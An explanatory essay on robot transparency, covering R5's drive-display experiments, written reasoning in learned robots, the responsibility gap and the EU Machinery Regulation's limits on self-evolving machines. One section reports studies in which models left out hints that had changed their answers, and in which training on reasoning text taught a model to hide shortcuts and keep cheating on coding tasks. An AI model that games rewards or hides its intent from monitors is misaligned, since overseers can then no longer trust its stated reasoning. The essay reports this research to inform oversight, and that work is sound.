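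When nothing else was happening, R5 roamed. If something came close to one of its front corners, it backed away and turned. If its heat sensor detected what might be a person, it moved about and flashed coloured lights to get the person to walk around in front of it, which helped to confirm the detection. Two other drives kept its head scanning as it moved and made it signal for help if its motors were straining. The last drive made it sleep to save its battery. Its priority rose steadily, but R5 could sleep only near an obstacle, because somebody might trip over it in the open.

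The program that chose among the drives sent a record of each step to a computer, which showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted the active ones. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online, about half of them with the diagram. In the second, 55 adults watched the robot in person at a science centre in Bristol, where the researchers turned the diagram on for some periods and off for others over three days. Participants then explained in writing what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. A researcher scored the answers for accuracy.

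| Result | Video only | Video with display | Robot only | Robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

In each experiment, a difference in accuracy this large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the display had no effect. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. About two-thirds of those who saw only the video said they understood the robot's objective, yet the group's average score was below two out of six.

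Even with the display, some participants misunderstood what R5 was doing. One with a science or engineering background thought it might be making a three-dimensional map before throwing something into a bucket, and another thought it was looking for certain colours. The diagram highlighted the sleep drive whenever R5 slept, but only one person who saw the diagram with the video identified this behaviour. For the second experiment, the researchers reworded their question about sleep and included the answers in the score. This should have raised the maximum to eight, but the paper still gives it as six, so an average of 3.52 may be less than half marks.

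Some of the improvement may have come simply from reading the labels. One drive was called "Detect Human", which is almost the answer to the question about the robot's task. The experiments are good evidence that a display helps people explain a robot's behaviour, but only indirect evidence that it helps them keep out of the robot's way, because the researchers did not ask anyone to predict R5's next move.

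Experts may need such help too, since Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that designers have difficulty working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them. A screen is impractical in many of the places where robots work. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud instead, and found that this improved observers' understanding about as much as the visual display did.

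### Readable without a world model

None of R5's six drives builds a map of the search area. The robot keeps a little information about the past, such as how far it has moved since it last confirmed a person, but otherwise responds to its current sensor readings. It is still easy to inspect because its designers divided its behaviour into a few named parts and had the program report which one was running.

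Lacking a world model is therefore different from being opaque. Thompson's evolved tone circuit had no world model either, and researchers never fully explained how it worked. The blind navigation agents did develop maps, but researchers had to experiment on the agents' memories to find them. Requiring an explicit world model may make a robot easier for an overseer to understand, but a simple list of behaviours with clear priorities can serve the same purpose with fewer resources.

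R5's display also reliably shows which drive ran, unless the reporting is faulty, because the program that selects the action generates the report. The drive's label is less trustworthy because a person chose it. "Detect Human" responds to body heat, so an animal can trigger it. A rescuer who saw that label light up might send a team into a collapsed building where there is only a dog.

### Written reasoning in learned robots

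A network like OpenVLA has no named drives to highlight. Some developers instead train a robot to write out its reasoning before it moves. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Zawalski and colleagues trained a policy based on OpenVLA to write a plan, the current step, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and objects. Its success rate on difficult new tasks was 28 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, with no additional robot demonstrations. People could also see from the text where the robot had gone wrong and correct it in words.

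These corrections worked, which is evidence that the text influences the movement, but the text may not contain everything that influences it. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports that robots trained on written reasoning can outperform ordinary ones even when they act without writing out their reasoning. Some of the benefit must therefore come from changes inside the network, which a supervisor can't read in the text.

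*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested more directly whether language models reveal what influenced them. Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and answering a question is very different from moving an arm, so these figures are not estimates for current robots. But they do show that reasoning can be fluent and relevant while omitting what determined the answer.

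Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which looked like an improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which someone relying on the text would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating.

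Robot developers could easily make the same mistake, though neither case involved a robot. Suppose a warehouse robot writes "I will push the trolley aside with my elbow", and its trainers penalise the sentence. The robot may learn to omit the sentence but still push the trolley. The trainers would do better to penalise the push, which they can detect with a force sensor whatever the robot writes.

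A robot is easier to check than a chatbot in one respect, because its movements can be recorded. If it writes that it will go round a person and then drives straight ahead, a program can compare the sentence with the recorded path and raise an alarm. Its stated reasons are harder to check. A robot that has stopped may write that it is waiting for someone to pass when it has lost track of its task. Either way, it stays still until the person leaves, so a tester has to have the person move away and see whether the robot sets off again.

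### The responsibility gap

The difficulty of predicting what a learning robot will do also affects who is to blame when it hurts somebody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines sometimes cannot fairly be blamed. He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour in response to experiences its maker did not choose, so the maker cannot predict what it will do, even in principle, and lacks the control that would justify blame. Matthias thought society was unlikely to give up these machines, so it would have to face cases that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover.

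For example, a hospital's delivery robot might learn that people step aside faster when it approaches quickly. It might then approach a patient on crutches who cannot step aside. The manufacturer never wrote a rule about hurrying people, the hospital never meant to teach one, and punishing the robot would make no sense.

One reply is that blame does not require so much foresight. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, because they could predict that risk even if they could not predict which child. The manufacturer likewise knew that the robot's behaviour would change and that a heavy machine moving fast near patients can injure them, and it could have fitted a speed limit that learning could not alter. It is therefore to blame for leaving out the limit, even though nobody could have foreseen the particular collision.

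This reply seems right for most of the harms robots are likely to cause, because collisions, crushing and falls are well-known dangers. It is weaker for kinds of harm that no competent engineer would have listed. So the gap is probably real but much smaller than Matthias suggests.

Deborah Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. People decide whether to release a machine they cannot predict, and they can agree beforehand who will answer for it. For example, a hospital could refuse to buy a learning robot unless the manufacturer accepted responsibility for whatever the robot learned. That would settle who has to answer for an accident, but a critic could object that accepting responsibility is different from having done wrong.

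The law can also make a manufacturer pay for harm without proof of fault, as it often does with defective products. The patient on crutches then gets compensation even if nobody deserves blame. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate blame from other kinds of responsibility, such as being able to explain what happened and taking care to prevent harm. Even after being compensated, the patient would not know why the robot sped up, but might find out from a record of its decisions.

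Making a robot's decisions visible may also lead people to give less credit or blame to the robot and more to the humans involved, as they did in earlier research cited by Wortham and colleagues. This makes sense for a robot like R5, because a visitor who can see that one drive outranked another might naturally ask who ranked them.

### How the EU limits learning after sale

Legislators can narrow the gap by restricting what a robot may learn. The EU's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) does this for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are meant to operate with some autonomy. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Machines lawfully put on the EU market before then can stay on sale. The Regulation excludes military and police machines, most road vehicles, and household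 appliances covered by certain other EU laws.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must set the limits of the machine's safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

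Suppose a manufacturer sells a cart for carrying meals around the third floor of a hospital, with a safety function that stops it 1 metre from a person. The cart is allowed to learn which corridors are busy at noon and choose better routes. It must not learn to stop at half a metre, even if the meals would arrive hotter, and it must not take the lift to the fourth floor. To comply, the manufacturer has to predict that the cart will stay within these limits (an outcome prediction), but not which route it will take. Kelly expected builders of autonomous robots to accept much the same trade-off.

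The limit on tasks will probably provide less protection with general-purpose humanoids. If a manufacturer defines the task as "handling goods" and the space as "indoors", the limit excludes very little, and the fixed limits on safety functions will have to provide most of the protection.

The risk assessment must cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that the manufacturer can foresee when it puts the machine on the market. It must also cover hazards from several machines working together as a single system, such as the jam in the line of delivery robots. This duty doesn't extend to hazards that nobody could have foreseen, so Matthias's gap can still arise in some cases. But if the meal cart learned to stop too late, the manufacturer could not excuse itself by saying the change was a surprise, because the Regulation requires it to prevent such changes.

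Responsibility can also pass to somebody who alters a robot after sale. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Under the Regulation's introductory notes, whoever makes such a change must reassess the machine's conformity. A warehouse that retrained a parcel robot to carry sheets of glass, and had to add a guard and alter the safety controls, would take on the duties of a manufacturer. If the robot had learned to act differently by itself, it would be harder to identify anyone who had modified it.

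### Explanations, records and stopping

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A display like R5's would partly meet this requirement. A learned robot's written reasoning might appear to meet it completely, but the rule contains no test of whether the stated reason is the real one. The rule also covers only operators, who include the people who install, clean and repair the machine. Visitors who happen to meet the robot, the people Wortham and colleagues were most interested in, have no right to this explanation, although the machine must respond to people "adequately and appropriately".

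The machine must be able to record data about the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. Records of interventions and of new versions of its safety software must stay available for five years after each upload. These records will help investigators establish which version was running and why the robot did or did not brake. They need not show why the main controller was steering the robot toward the patient, since the one-year rule covers only the safety systems. The Regulation requires the records solely to let manufacturers demonstrate compliance to a national authority that asks for them, so an injured person would need another legal route to see them.

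Stopping also takes priority over learning. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. It must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which matters for a humanoid that might fall on someone. Once the machine has stopped, it must normally cut the power to its motors. The Regulation allows the power to stay on if the machine's operation requires it, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A robot that has to keep its balance while standing still would need this exception.

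### Which robots need an outside assessment

The Regulation requires an independent body to assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. This is its strictest procedure, and a learned controller that only does the robot's ordinary work does not trigger it. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to use something like the Simplex architecture, with a learned main controller and a fixed safety filter that engineers can verify.

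The Regulation is less clear about safety functions that depend on a trained network, such as one that recognises people so that the robot can stop for them. It does not define "self-evolving". Its introductory notes exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a network whose weights no longer change could fit that description. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests a broader reading, in which a pre-trained model may count as self-evolving if it adapts its behaviour during operation. Intertek sells certification services, so it would benefit from the broader reading, and its opinion is not official.

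Kumar and colleagues trained a walking controller that adapts its gait by a fixed rule. If predictability is the concern, the narrower reading makes more sense, because earlier tests of the controller still apply. But the European Union's other reasons for requiring an outside assessment, opacity and dependence on data, support the broader reading, since a network with fixed weights can be just as opaque as one that is still learning.

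*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, took machinery out of the main high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. In the AI Act, such requirements cover matters like record-keeping and human oversight. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German occupational safety body, describes the change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

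The Machinery Regulation's limits on learning will apply for about eighteen months without the additional AI requirements. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products until August 2028, so this delay does not put machinery behind other products.

Manufacturers were still waiting for much of the official advice on these rules in November 2026. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four draft chapters of its own guide, on subjects including cybersecurity and seat restraints. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. Even the complete guide will not be legally binding, so a manufacturer that reads "self-evolving" narrowly may not know whether it is right until an authority or a court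 decides.
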